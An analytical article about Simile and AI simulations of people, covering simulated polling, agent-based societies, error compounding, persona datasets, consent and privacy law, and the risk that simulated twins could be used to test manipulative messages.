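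Simulation may be more useful for predicting turnout. Dimock writes that polls measure attitudes well but have trouble predicting who will vote, since people tend to report what they hope to do. A model trained on records of what people actually did might correct for this, which is Simile's argument for collecting behavioral data. Warner likewise doubts that other data would beat asking people whom they will vote for, but thinks Electric Twin's system could help with turnout.

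### Asking people as a matter of principle

Pew would object to simulated polls even if they were accurate. Kennedy accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. Polls let political leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) likewise states that all of Pew's surveys must ask real people.

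A random sample gives nearly every adult some chance of being asked, even though a poll of 1,000 people leaves out nearly everyone, and those who are asked can say something nobody predicted. The absence of real respondents is a weak objection to simulation when a company is choosing a package, since the company can decide for itself how much risk to take. The objection is much stronger when a government cites simulated public support for a policy, because the people it acts for would have had no part in producing the number.

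Simulated polls could also damage real ones. Marlar and Ritter acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust, which Gallup depends on to get interviews. Someone who has read that pollsters make up their respondents has less reason to spend 20 minutes answering questions. If response rates fell further as a result, polls would become more expensive and less reliable, and simulations would lose the human answers they need for calibration.

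## From single answers to simulated societies

In a simulated poll, each agent answers independently of the others. In real life, opinions, fashions and panics spread from person to person. Park told Latent Space that in five or ten years he would like to see a simulation of all eight billion people on Earth, living in a detailed environment and affecting one another.

He would use it to ask when bank runs happen, how nations could cooperate on climate change, and which signals precede the collapse of a democracy. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he imagined simulations that would each take many months and cost $100 million to run. He calls the goal a "CERN of human society", after the European physics laboratory.

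Simile's simulations today are much smaller. According to Park, they contain tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of agents, and most customers question the agents separately. Simile also runs some simulations in which agents affect one another over time, such as rehearsals of earnings calls. It does not simulate elections.

### Schelling's grid

Park models this work on that of Thomas Schelling, an American economist who used an agent-based model to study housing segregation around 1970. In such a model, many separate actors follow simple rules, and the researcher observes the resulting pattern. Schelling's actors, called residents here to distinguish them from language-model agents, were dots of two colors. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes how each resident checks what share of its neighbors has its own color and, if the share is too low, moves to an empty cell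 chosen at random.

Suppose six red and six blue residents live on a grid of 16 cells. Each wants at least a third of its neighbors, the residents directly above, below, left and right of it, to share its color.

| Row | Start | After four moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – R B – | B – – R |
| 2 | B B R R | B B R R |
| 3 | R R B B | R R B B |
| 4 | – B R – | R – – B |

At the start, eight of the 12 residents are discontented. The four in the top and bottom rows have no neighbors of their own color, and the four in the middle have one in four. Suppose chance produces these moves:

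1. The red resident in row 1 moves to the top right corner, where one of its two neighbors is red.
2. The blue resident in row 1 now has two red neighbors and moves to the top left corner, where its only neighbor is blue.
3. The blue resident in row 4 moves to the bottom right corner, where one of its two neighbors is blue.
4. The red resident in row 4 now has two blue neighbors and moves to the bottom left corner, where its only neighbor is red.

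Everyone is now content, including the four in the middle, who never moved but each lost a neighbor of the other color. The average share of same-color neighbors has risen from 25 percent to 67 percent, although nobody wanted more than a third. A survey of the residents would have found only their mild preference, so a researcher has to simulate their moves to find the segregation.

Park's claim to Latent Space that even a very small preference makes a society segregate completely is too strong. *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (2010) reports that the striking clusters seen in very small simulated cities do not persist in large ones. *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, 2013) proves that in some situations less tolerant residents almost certainly produce less segregation. If a model as simple as Schelling's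 can behave differently at different sizes, a simulation that works with 1,000 agents may not work with eight billion.

Park also hopes work like Simile's could win a Nobel Prize, as Schelling did in 2005. Schelling won for his work on game theory, not for the segregation model.

### What richer agents gain and lose

A language-model agent can take into account factors that a model of red and blue dots leaves out, such as rent, schools and nearby relatives, and it can talk to its neighbors before it decides. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) explains that hand-written rules capture overall patterns but struggle with the way real individuals respond to context.

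But the researcher can no longer inspect the rule behind each move. On the grid above, anyone can check each move, or lower the required share from a third to a quarter and see that the same four residents still move. A language model has no such number to look up or change. An agent may write that it moved because of the school, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe what determined the choice. The review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* concludes that language models may therefore worsen the field's old problems with validation.

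Simulated people also tend to vary too little, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research in which they drift toward an "average persona". This lack of variation matters more when agents interact than when they answer a survey.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors. The first will withdraw whatever the others do, the second will withdraw once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up withdrawing. If the second depositor waits for two withdrawals instead, only the first person withdraws, even though a survey would hardly distinguish the two groups. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out this arithmetic for riots in 1978.

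Depositors wait for between 0 and 99 other withdrawals before making their own, with an average of 49.5. The best prompted agents in the Stanford study kept 87 percent of the spread in participants' answers. If a simulation kept the same share of the depositors' spread around that average, the most nervous depositor would wait for about six withdrawals. Nobody would withdraw first, so the simulated bank would be safe.

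### Runs that converge and runs that diverge

Sonya Huang asked Park whether errors accumulate when one imperfect agent tells another something. He replied that it depends on the question. Some simulations converge, reaching much the same result despite small errors. His example is a social network, where a few members always end up with far more connections than the rest. Other simulations diverge, so a small early difference can change the outcome. Park's examples are an election and whether the First World War was inevitable.

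Errors compound when a simulation predicts a chain of events. The best prompted Stanford agents matched 72.8 percent of participants' survey answers. If a result depends on five steps, and each is right 72.8 percent of the time independently of the others, all five will be right about 20 percent of the time (0.728⁵). With ten steps, this falls to 4 percent. Some of the error comes from human inconsistency. Participants repeated their own answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so on the same assumption they would repeat five in a row 32 percent of the time.

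When only the total matters, a simulation can be right even if some of its steps are wrong. If ten agents wrongly withdraw their money and ten others wrongly leave it in, the total number of withdrawals is still correct. Errors don't cancel this way when all the agents err in the same direction, or when it matters who acts first, as it does in the bank run.

Over time, the result also depends on how much of an existing error carries over to the next step. Suppose a simulation of a bank adds a new error of one percentage point at every step, always in the same direction.

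| Share of earlier error carried over | Error after 5 steps | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 100% | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 120% | 7.4 points | 26.0 points |

A shop that cuts its prices whenever sales fall pulls the market back toward normal, so errors fade, as in the first row. Depositors who watch one another amplify each withdrawal, so errors grow, as in the last row. Real societies contain both kinds of feedback, and Park acknowledges that predicting which simulations will converge is still an open problem.

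Convergence is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If almost any agents would form a network with a few highly connected members, finding such a network doesn't show that the agents behave like people. A company usually wants to know which product will become popular, not whether some product will, and the answer may diverge even when the overall pattern converges.

### Why a hundred matching runs can all be wrong

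When runs of a simulation diverge, Park proposes running it perhaps 100 times, counting how often each result occurs, and calculating a level of confidence from those counts. If a candidate wins 95 of 100 simulated elections, the usual statistics give a range of about 89 to 98 percent for the share of all possible runs that the candidate would win. More runs would narrow that range but, as with simulated polls, would not reveal an error that all the runs share, such as simulated voters who are a little too conservative.

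Xiao, Yin and Shan (2023) measured this kind of stability in an early study, *Simulating Public Administration Crisis*. They put more than 100 agents on a simulated island and polluted its water with lead. When they repeated a day from the same starting conditions, the agents' movements had a correlation of 0.94 across runs. The simulation was consistent, but they could not compare it with real events because the island was fictional.

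A consistent result can depend on details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told every agent to be strategic and earn as much as possible, but wrote this description as a paragraph, a list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents described in a list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents described in a paragraph. They ran each version 30 times, so chance does not explain the gap.

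The same change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format was harmless. Other choices mattered little. Changing how the program presented the earlier rounds, for example, usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. These are older models, and newer ones may be steadier.

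The choice of model can shape a whole simulated society. Huxiu describes an experiment in which Emergence AI built five worlds with ten agents each. Four worlds each ran on a single model (Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok), and the fifth ran on a mixture. Some worlds fell into chaos, some collapsed because the agents cooperated too little, and some developed a fairly stable government. Each setup had only one world, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, it would be risky to study failing democracies with a simulation whose government may depend on which company's model it uses.

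Ye and colleagues want researchers to vary such details and claim only the results that hold across the variations. This would be cheap for a ten-round game, but not for the simulations Park imagines. At $100 million each, 100 runs would cost $10 billion, and doing 100 runs for each combination of three formats and four models would cost $120 billion.

### The cost of eight billion interviews

The Stanford researchers paid each participant $60 for the first phase of their study. Paying eight billion people at that rate would cost $480 billion, before any spending on computers. The $300 million that Simile raised in its first two funding rounds would cover five million people, or one in 1,600.

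Time is an even tighter limit. At 50,000 people a week, which is in line with Park's figures, Simile would need about 3,000 years to interview everyone alive today. Interviewing all 40 million people its partners are said to reach would cover half a percent of humanity.

A simulation of everyone would therefore have to infer nearly all its agents from other people. The simplest way would be to copy each interviewed person about 1,600 times. Pollsters do something similar when they weight answers, and it works well enough for an average. In a multi-agent simulation, however, 1,600 copies of a nervous depositor would all withdraw their money at the same moment, while the real people they represent would differ. Simile would have to vary the copies, and doing that realistically would require data on how similar people differ.

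All the Stanford participants were also American adults interviewed in English, so the study provides no evidence about how well such interviews would predict the behavior of people in other countries, such as farmers in Bangladesh.

Many questions don't require eight billion agents. Park told Latent Space that customers want more agents mainly to select narrow groups, not for greater statistical certainty. The number of agents matters in itself only when it changes how people interact, as in Schelling's model.

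### Personas without interviews

Others have reached such numbers by generating personas instead of interviewing people. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents one billion personas from Tencent, the Chinese technology company. According to The Decoder, the researchers had a program derive personas from web texts and then add others based on their relationships to the first ones. One of Park's interviewers inaccurately described the collection as a combination of every profession with every background.

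Tencent made the collection to produce varied training data for AI, not to represent the world's population. A billion descriptions can be useful for that purpose even if they include far too many programmers. Park admires the scale but says the method relies on the statistics a language model has already learned, and that if those were right, "then we have solved simulation".

The MatrAIx project, led by researchers at Harvard and MIT, tried to get the statistics right. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe 8.3 billion records with up to 1,290 attributes each, such as age, language and attitude to risk. A program fills in most of the records one attribute at a time, using the attributes it has already chosen. The chance of each value is proportional to

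share in the whole population × adjustment for the person's other attributes × 0 or 1

The last factor rules out impossible combinations. The table uses invented figures to show how the program might choose the English proficiency of a North American whose first language is English.

| Proficiency | Share of population | Adjustment | Allowed | Product | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.05 | 15 | 1 | 0.75 | 83% |
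| Fluent | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Basic | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6% |
| None | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

This prevents absurd people, but Li and colleagues connect two attributes directly only when a source reports how they are related. The 1,290 attributes form more than 800,000 pairs, and nobody has measured the relationship in most of them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that real data is too fragmented to reconstruct realistic whole people. One survey may record income and another views on immigration, but neither shows which incomes and views occur together in the same person.

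Li and colleagues also built records from real people's data. Of the 599,847 they released, 54 percent come from Wikipedia biographies and 19 percent from a survey of software developers. They added 400,000 generated records to make the whole set roughly match world statistics on age, region, gender and whether people live in a city. Matching those four traits doesn't make the personas' opinions or habits representative.

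Li and colleagues ran 18,189 separate trials in which an agent answered a survey or used a chatbot, website or app. The trials shared no information, so the personas did not live in a world together, despite the paper's subtitle, *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents*. In a further 400 trials, agents correctly showed or withheld an assigned behavior 91.5 percent of the time. This measures how well the agents follow a description, not whether the description fits anyone or whether such a person would act that way. Li and colleagues recommend using the system to find faults in a product before its release, and write that human studies are still needed before anyone applies the results to real populations.

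### Comparing simulated societies with real ones

Multi-agent simulations have also grown quickly. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 earlier platforms, one of which can run a million agents. It classifies only four of the 11 as aiming to match real data, including the Stanford study, whose agents do not interact.

SocioVerse2 is among the most ambitious attempts at that comparison. At each step, the agents act on what they know about their surroundings, and their actions change those surroundings for the next step. A researcher can copy the simulation at any moment, change one thing in the copy and compare the two. Zhang and colleagues applied the system to seven cases, including segregation in Chicago, competition between car brands in Germany, and indexes of consumer confidence and business activity.

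The two indexes are a good test because Zhang and colleagues estimated values from after the language model's training data ended, which the model could not have memorized. But they also write that in every case researchers replaced parts of the system after inspecting its records, and had a say in "deciding which version is reported". If the researchers knew the real figures when they chose, the reported match would overstate how well the system predicts something new. They could avoid this by choosing the version in advance, as Verasight did with its Senate forecasts.

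Other simulations have tested policies without a real outcome for comparison. In one described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), labeling posts with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers reduced the spread of misinformation, while encouraging comments did not. The work recommends treating such findings as hypotheses for field experiments. Researchers have already simulated a universal basic income in this way, a topic Park said he might like to tackle.

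In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) show how agreeable a simulated public can be. They based 3,200 agents on Canadians who took part in an international survey of adult skills, and asked the agents about 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. The agents rated their support in the upper half of the scale 99.5 percent of the time. The researchers then arranged 1,533 conversations between agents who disagreed, but only nine of the policies had both a clear critic and a clear supporter. They do not present the results as Canadian public opinion, but a government that used such agents to look for early signs of revolt would probably not find any.

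Better agents alone would not solve these problems. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that collective outcomes often depend on institutions, who sees what, and the order in which people act. For example, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents. When they showed each agent ten recommended posts instead of five, without changing the agents themselves, the share of interaction between agents with similar views rose from 54 to 57 percent. To simulate a bank run, Simile would likewise need to model withdrawal limits, deposit insurance and the speed of rumors as carefully as it models depositors.

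Park's largest questions are also the hardest to test. Researchers can check a model against thousands of purchases, but far fewer democracies have collapsed, and most of those collapses are described in language models' training data. A simulation that reproduced the fall of the Weimar Republic might be repeating those descriptions rather than predicting how people would behave.

### When people learn of the forecast

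A forecast about a society can change the society. Suppose that 20 percent of a bank's customers would withdraw their money this month, and that publishing a forecast adds half of the forecast figure to the total:

actual withdrawals = 20% + 0.5 × published forecast

If the bank's regulator publishes the correct figure of 20 percent, 30 percent of customers withdraw. The regulator would have to publish 40 percent to be right, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, but that forecast would double the withdrawals. If customers reacted twice as strongly, no forecast below 100 percent would be right.

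A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may choose another, and a government that hears of a coming revolt may change course. If decision-makers use a simulation to avoid a bad outcome, as Park intends, its forecast will often look wrong. To judge it, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the warning.

A simulation could include the publication of its own forecast, but its developers would need to know how strongly people react to such forecasts, and they have little experience to draw on. Park compares his goal to psychohistory, the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that predicts the fate of a galactic empire. Its predictions hold only while the population doesn't know about them.

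Simile's customers can keep their results private, which limits this problem but also prevents outsiders from checking the forecasts. Secrecy would not help if both sides used simulations. For example, if financial analysts also rehearsed earnings calls, as executives do, each side would prepare for how the other had behaved in its simulation, and the real call could differ from both simulations.

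## Consent, privacy and manipulation

Simulating a real person requires facts about them, and the most useful ones are often private. The Stanford participant from the rural town told the AI interviewer about an untreated head injury in elementary school, the mood swings that followed, a leave of absence from graduate school and a move to another state to get married. Simile looks for similar material. Park told Latent Space that even someone's trauma can inform a model.

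### Why removing a name may not be enough

Park and colleagues used a program to replace participants' names with pseudonyms throughout the data, but still warned participants that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging". When they published a short excerpt from one interview, they also removed the participant's age, the town's location, and the fields of study, jobs, graduate school and type of business mentioned.

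Participants had also given the interviewer their date of birth. Suppose a transcript names a town with 5,000 adults whose ages are spread evenly from 18 to 77. There are about 22,000 possible birth dates, so roughly 80 percent of these adults share theirs with nobody else in town. Someone with a list of residents and their birth dates could identify the participant in most such transcripts. A life story also contains facts about parents, former partners and employers, none of whom agreed to take part.

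An agent can leak the same information, because anyone who can ask it open questions can extract details of the person's life from the transcript piece by piece. Stanford therefore openly shares only combined results and requires a review for researchers who want individual answers to new questions.

Combined results can also expose someone if a customer can choose the group. Suppose a company asks 50 twins whether they have ever been treated for depression, and 12 say yes. It then filters out the only dentist and gets 11, so it knows the dentist's twin said yes. That answer may be only a guess, but the company could treat it as a fact about the dentist. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both groups are large. The software would have to stop customers from asking the same question of two groups that differ by one person, or add a little random noise to the totals. Park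 mentioned no such protection when he described Simile's filters to Latent Space.

### What participants agreed to

The Stanford team worked on its consent procedure with the university's ethics board for more than six months. The team told participants that it would build models to simulate how they might behave, that other researchers might use the models for academic purposes, and that future models might infer more about them than is possible today. It also promised to tell participants about changes in the technology that affect their privacy.

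Simile's public statements are much less specific. Its privacy policy and the agreement each participant accepts would contain the binding terms, but neither Park nor the company's launch statements summarize those terms.

| | Stanford study | Simile's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | For a simulation used in research | People join "with consent" |
| Pay | $60, then $30, plus bonuses | "Incentives", with no amount |
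| Permitted use | Academic research only | Commercial studies for customers |
| Reuse | By researchers, under the study's access rules | In all later studies |
| Withdrawal | At any time, with deletion on request for 25 years | No terms given |

The Stanford researchers have not released the interviews or the agents built from them, and say they will never use either commercially. The university holds the data, so the founders could take their method to Simile but not the interviews. If Simile has kept to Stanford's terms, it did not build its product on those interviews. The Next Web (2026) reports that Simile ran two-hour interviews with 1,000 representative participants. That article may refer to the roughly 1,000 Gallup panel members whose interviews Simile uses, or it may confuse Stanford's study with Simile's work.

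Stanford interviewed more people than the number of agents suggests. The study's web server recorded 1,553 people finishing the first phase, about 500 more than the 1,052 in the final sample. The right to withdraw also matters to those who dropped out, because the researchers used their data to compare them with those who stayed.

Consent is more doubtful for the participants in SocSci210, the public collection of social science experiments. They agreed to take part in academic studies, some of them years before anyone sold digital twins. The matching figures for the CVS program suggest that Simile trained a commercial model on their answers, which few of them could have expected. The risk to each person is small, since the dataset has only a few answers from each, along with demographic facts.

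People who agree to an interview can decide what to tell the interviewer, but they have little control over what a company uses a model to infer from their answers, and they may not expect those inferences. In the longer version of its launch statement, Simile writes that people make tradeoffs "they'll never confess in surveys", and it wants to predict those choices.

Withdrawal is simple when an agent consists of a transcript in a prompt, because deleting the transcript deletes the agent. It is harder once a company has trained a model on the person's answers, because the training slightly changes millions or billions of numbers in the model, and removing any one of them would not undo the effect. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that person's answers, which would be expensive to do for every request. Stanford promises to honor deletion requests only "to the best of our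 ability".

### When a pharmacy's records feed the agents

People who sit for an interview know they are providing material for a simulation, whereas pharmacy customers hand over a prescription because they need the drug. CVS has used customer records to calibrate its agents, and Park told Latent Space that other Simile clients have been willing to give the company a glimpse of how their users behave.

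Records also let a company act on a prediction about a particular person. If a twin is based on an anonymous volunteer, CVS can use a prediction that the volunteer will stop taking their pills to study patients in general. If the twin were linked to a patient's account, CVS could send that patient a reminder, or its insurance business could treat the patient as a higher risk. CVS has described using its twins for research, not for decisions about individual patients.

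In the United States, the main law on such records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers pharmacies, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. A pharmacy doesn't need a patient's permission to use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include quality improvement and business planning. It needs written permission for marketing, though some messages are exempt, such as reminders to refill a current prescription. Using twins to improve the refill process therefore looks like permitted planning, but using a patient's record to sell that patient something else could require permission. How HIPAA applies to a lasting simulation of a patient appears to be untested.

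Under HIPAA, if CVS gave Simile identifiable records, Simile could use them for CVS under a contract, but generally not to improve a model it sells to others. HIPAA stops applying once the records no longer identify anyone. A company can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates and locations smaller than a state, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Replacing names with pseudonyms would remove only one of the 18. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

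What people tell Simile directly usually falls outside HIPAA, unless Simile is interviewing them on behalf of a pharmacy or insurer, so other US laws matter more. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and it has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2022, it ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data the company had collected from children without their parents' consent. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers, which could include a twin's answer about depression, though no court appears to have decided whether it does.

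### Profiling under European law

Simile works with survey panels that reach tens of millions of people around the world. The General Data Protection Regulation would generally apply to those in the European Union. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, preferences or behavior. Using a twin to simulate an identifiable person fits this definition almost exactly.

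EU law gives extra protection to data on health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions, and a company like Simile would normally need explicit consent to use it. A two-hour life interview is likely to touch on most of these subjects. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, which is relevant to Simile because its homepage offers simulations of how employees respond to change.

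The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Choosing a package after questioning 10,000 twins is not such a decision, but setting one person's insurance premium from a twin's answers probably would be. In 2023 the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Simile might be responsible for a prediction about a person even if a customer is the one who acts on it, though nobody has tested this for a digital twin.

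It is also unsettled whether a model trained on interviews still contains personal data after the company deletes the transcripts. European data protection authorities said in 2024 that such models are not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. If a model does contain personal data, a person's right to deletion could extend to the model.

### The risks Simile's founders described

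In May 2025 Stanford HAI published a policy brief by three of Simile's founders and their fellow researchers on the study of a thousand Americans. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025) warns about three kinds of harm. People may rely on inaccurate agents, leaks may expose the interviews, and someone may use an agent to damage a participant's reputation.

Better accuracy reduces the harm from over-reliance but not the other two harms. Someone could manipulate an agent into making a racist remark and publish it as the participant's own view. An accurate agent could be more harmful, because it might reveal an opinion the participant holds but has kept from an employer.

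The brief also raises the question of simulating the dead. The oldest Stanford participant was 84, so the researchers will probably face this question well before the 25-year period for deletion requests ends.

The researchers recommend "bright-line rules" on what simulations of people may be used for, and rights for participants to see and delete their data. They want policymakers to use agents only for tasks on which the agents have been validated. They kept their own agents off the public internet, allowed access to them only for research, and urged other researchers to do the same. Simile hasn't broken this rule, because it sells access to a different set of agents, but its business depends on commercial use, which the founders excluded at Stanford.

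They also suggested an audit log for every agent. Participants could see what their agents were doing and later forbid a use they had allowed. Consent would then mean much more than a form signed once, but the log would be awkward for a company, because a complete one would show thousands of participants what Simile's customers plan to sell. Simile could instead list the type of customer and the subject, such as "a drinks company, packaging", and let participants exclude whole subjects. Its launch statements do not mention a log.

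### Finding the message that works

Park told Latent Space that a simulation at its best starts with a goal and finds the steps that lead to it. The goal can be anything. A health campaign could use CVS's finding about refill worries to reassure patients who are afraid to start a drug. Someone who wanted people to distrust the same drug could use that finding to spread rumors of a shortage. Both would write many messages, test them on the same twins and send the one that worked best in the test.

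Propagandists can already test messages on real people, but they risk exposure because those people may complain, report the message or show it to a journalist. With simulated people, they could try a thousand lies in private and publish only the most effective one.

The published evidence doesn't show how well agents would help a propagandist choose messages. The Stanford agents ranked the effects of five experiments well, and choosing between messages requires the same skill. But those experiments didn't test propaganda, and agents do worse on narrow groups, which manipulators often want to reach. A propagandist also loses little when a lie fails, and so can tolerate more mistakes than a health agency, whose bad messages can hurt patients.

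In its longer launch statement, Simile warns that simulators "can help society – or be used to manipulate it" and promises consent, privacy-preserving methods and safeguards against misuse, but doesn't describe them. The shorter statement on its website contains neither the warning nor the promise. It says companies use the product to "model litigation outcomes, and test policy changes", without specifying whether these are company or government policies.

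Asked about politics, Park said that Simile has "not worked deeply" there, although there is certainly demand. He wants the company to develop guardrails and a view on how the technology should be used before it serves such markets. This order is sensible, but his wording leaves room for some political work, and he set no conditions for starting more. One of the hosts described an episode of *The West Wing* in which the president's staff use a disguised poll to learn how voters would react to his hidden illness. The host said he would use a simulation for this if he could trust it, and Park agreed.

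The law covers only part of the problem. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. It also treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but exempts those whose output voters never see directly, such as tools for organizing a campaign. This exemption might cover a simulator that only ranks messages written by campaign staff, even though its purpose is persuasion rather than logistics, but regulators have not yet settled the question. In the United States, the Constitution strongly protects political speech, so a broad ban on testing campaign messages with simulators would probably be challenged in court.

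### Who speaks for the people in the simulation?

Park sees simulation as a way to give people more influence. He told Latent Space that companies like to say they consult their customers but rarely do, because asking people is slow and expensive and most people are unavailable. He said simulation could ensure that people's voices are "always represented in rooms where the decisions for them is made". Simile calls this "representation at scale".

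William Agnew, Stevie Bergman and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), a review of proposals to replace human participants with AI. They argue that these proposals conflict with the values that participation is meant to serve, including representation and inclusion. People who take part in research can influence it by objecting to a question, raising a different problem or refusing to continue. They lose that power when a model answers for them.

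Suppose a pharmacy asks which of three reminders would work best. A patient's twin picks one, but the patient might reply that reminders are useless because the drug costs too much, and might tell a reporter if the pharmacy ignored the complaint. A developer could let twins give open answers, and some would probably mention the price, but a twin can't take the complaint further if the pharmacy ignores it.

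An agent built from a person's interview may give an answer that the person refused to give. The Stanford researchers instructed their AI interviewer not to press anyone who explicitly declined to answer for privacy reasons. But the agent has to choose one of the answers offered when it gets a survey question on the same subject.

Agnew and colleagues' argument is strongest against agents invented from a few demographic facts, since no real person has agreed to be represented by them. Simile's agents are at least based on real people who were asked and paid. But Park and his team don't claim that even two-hour interviews let them simulate people's personalities perfectly, according to Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality*, and Simile's interviews are shorter.

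The disagreement depends partly on what would happen without the simulation. If a company would otherwise have asked nobody, simulating people with digital twins can reveal a problem and so help those people, even though they never learn of it. If the company would have asked 500 patients and now asks none, those patients have lost a chance to object. Simile could reduce that loss by showing participants some of their twins' answers and paying them to correct the wrong ones, which would also show Simile where its agents fail.
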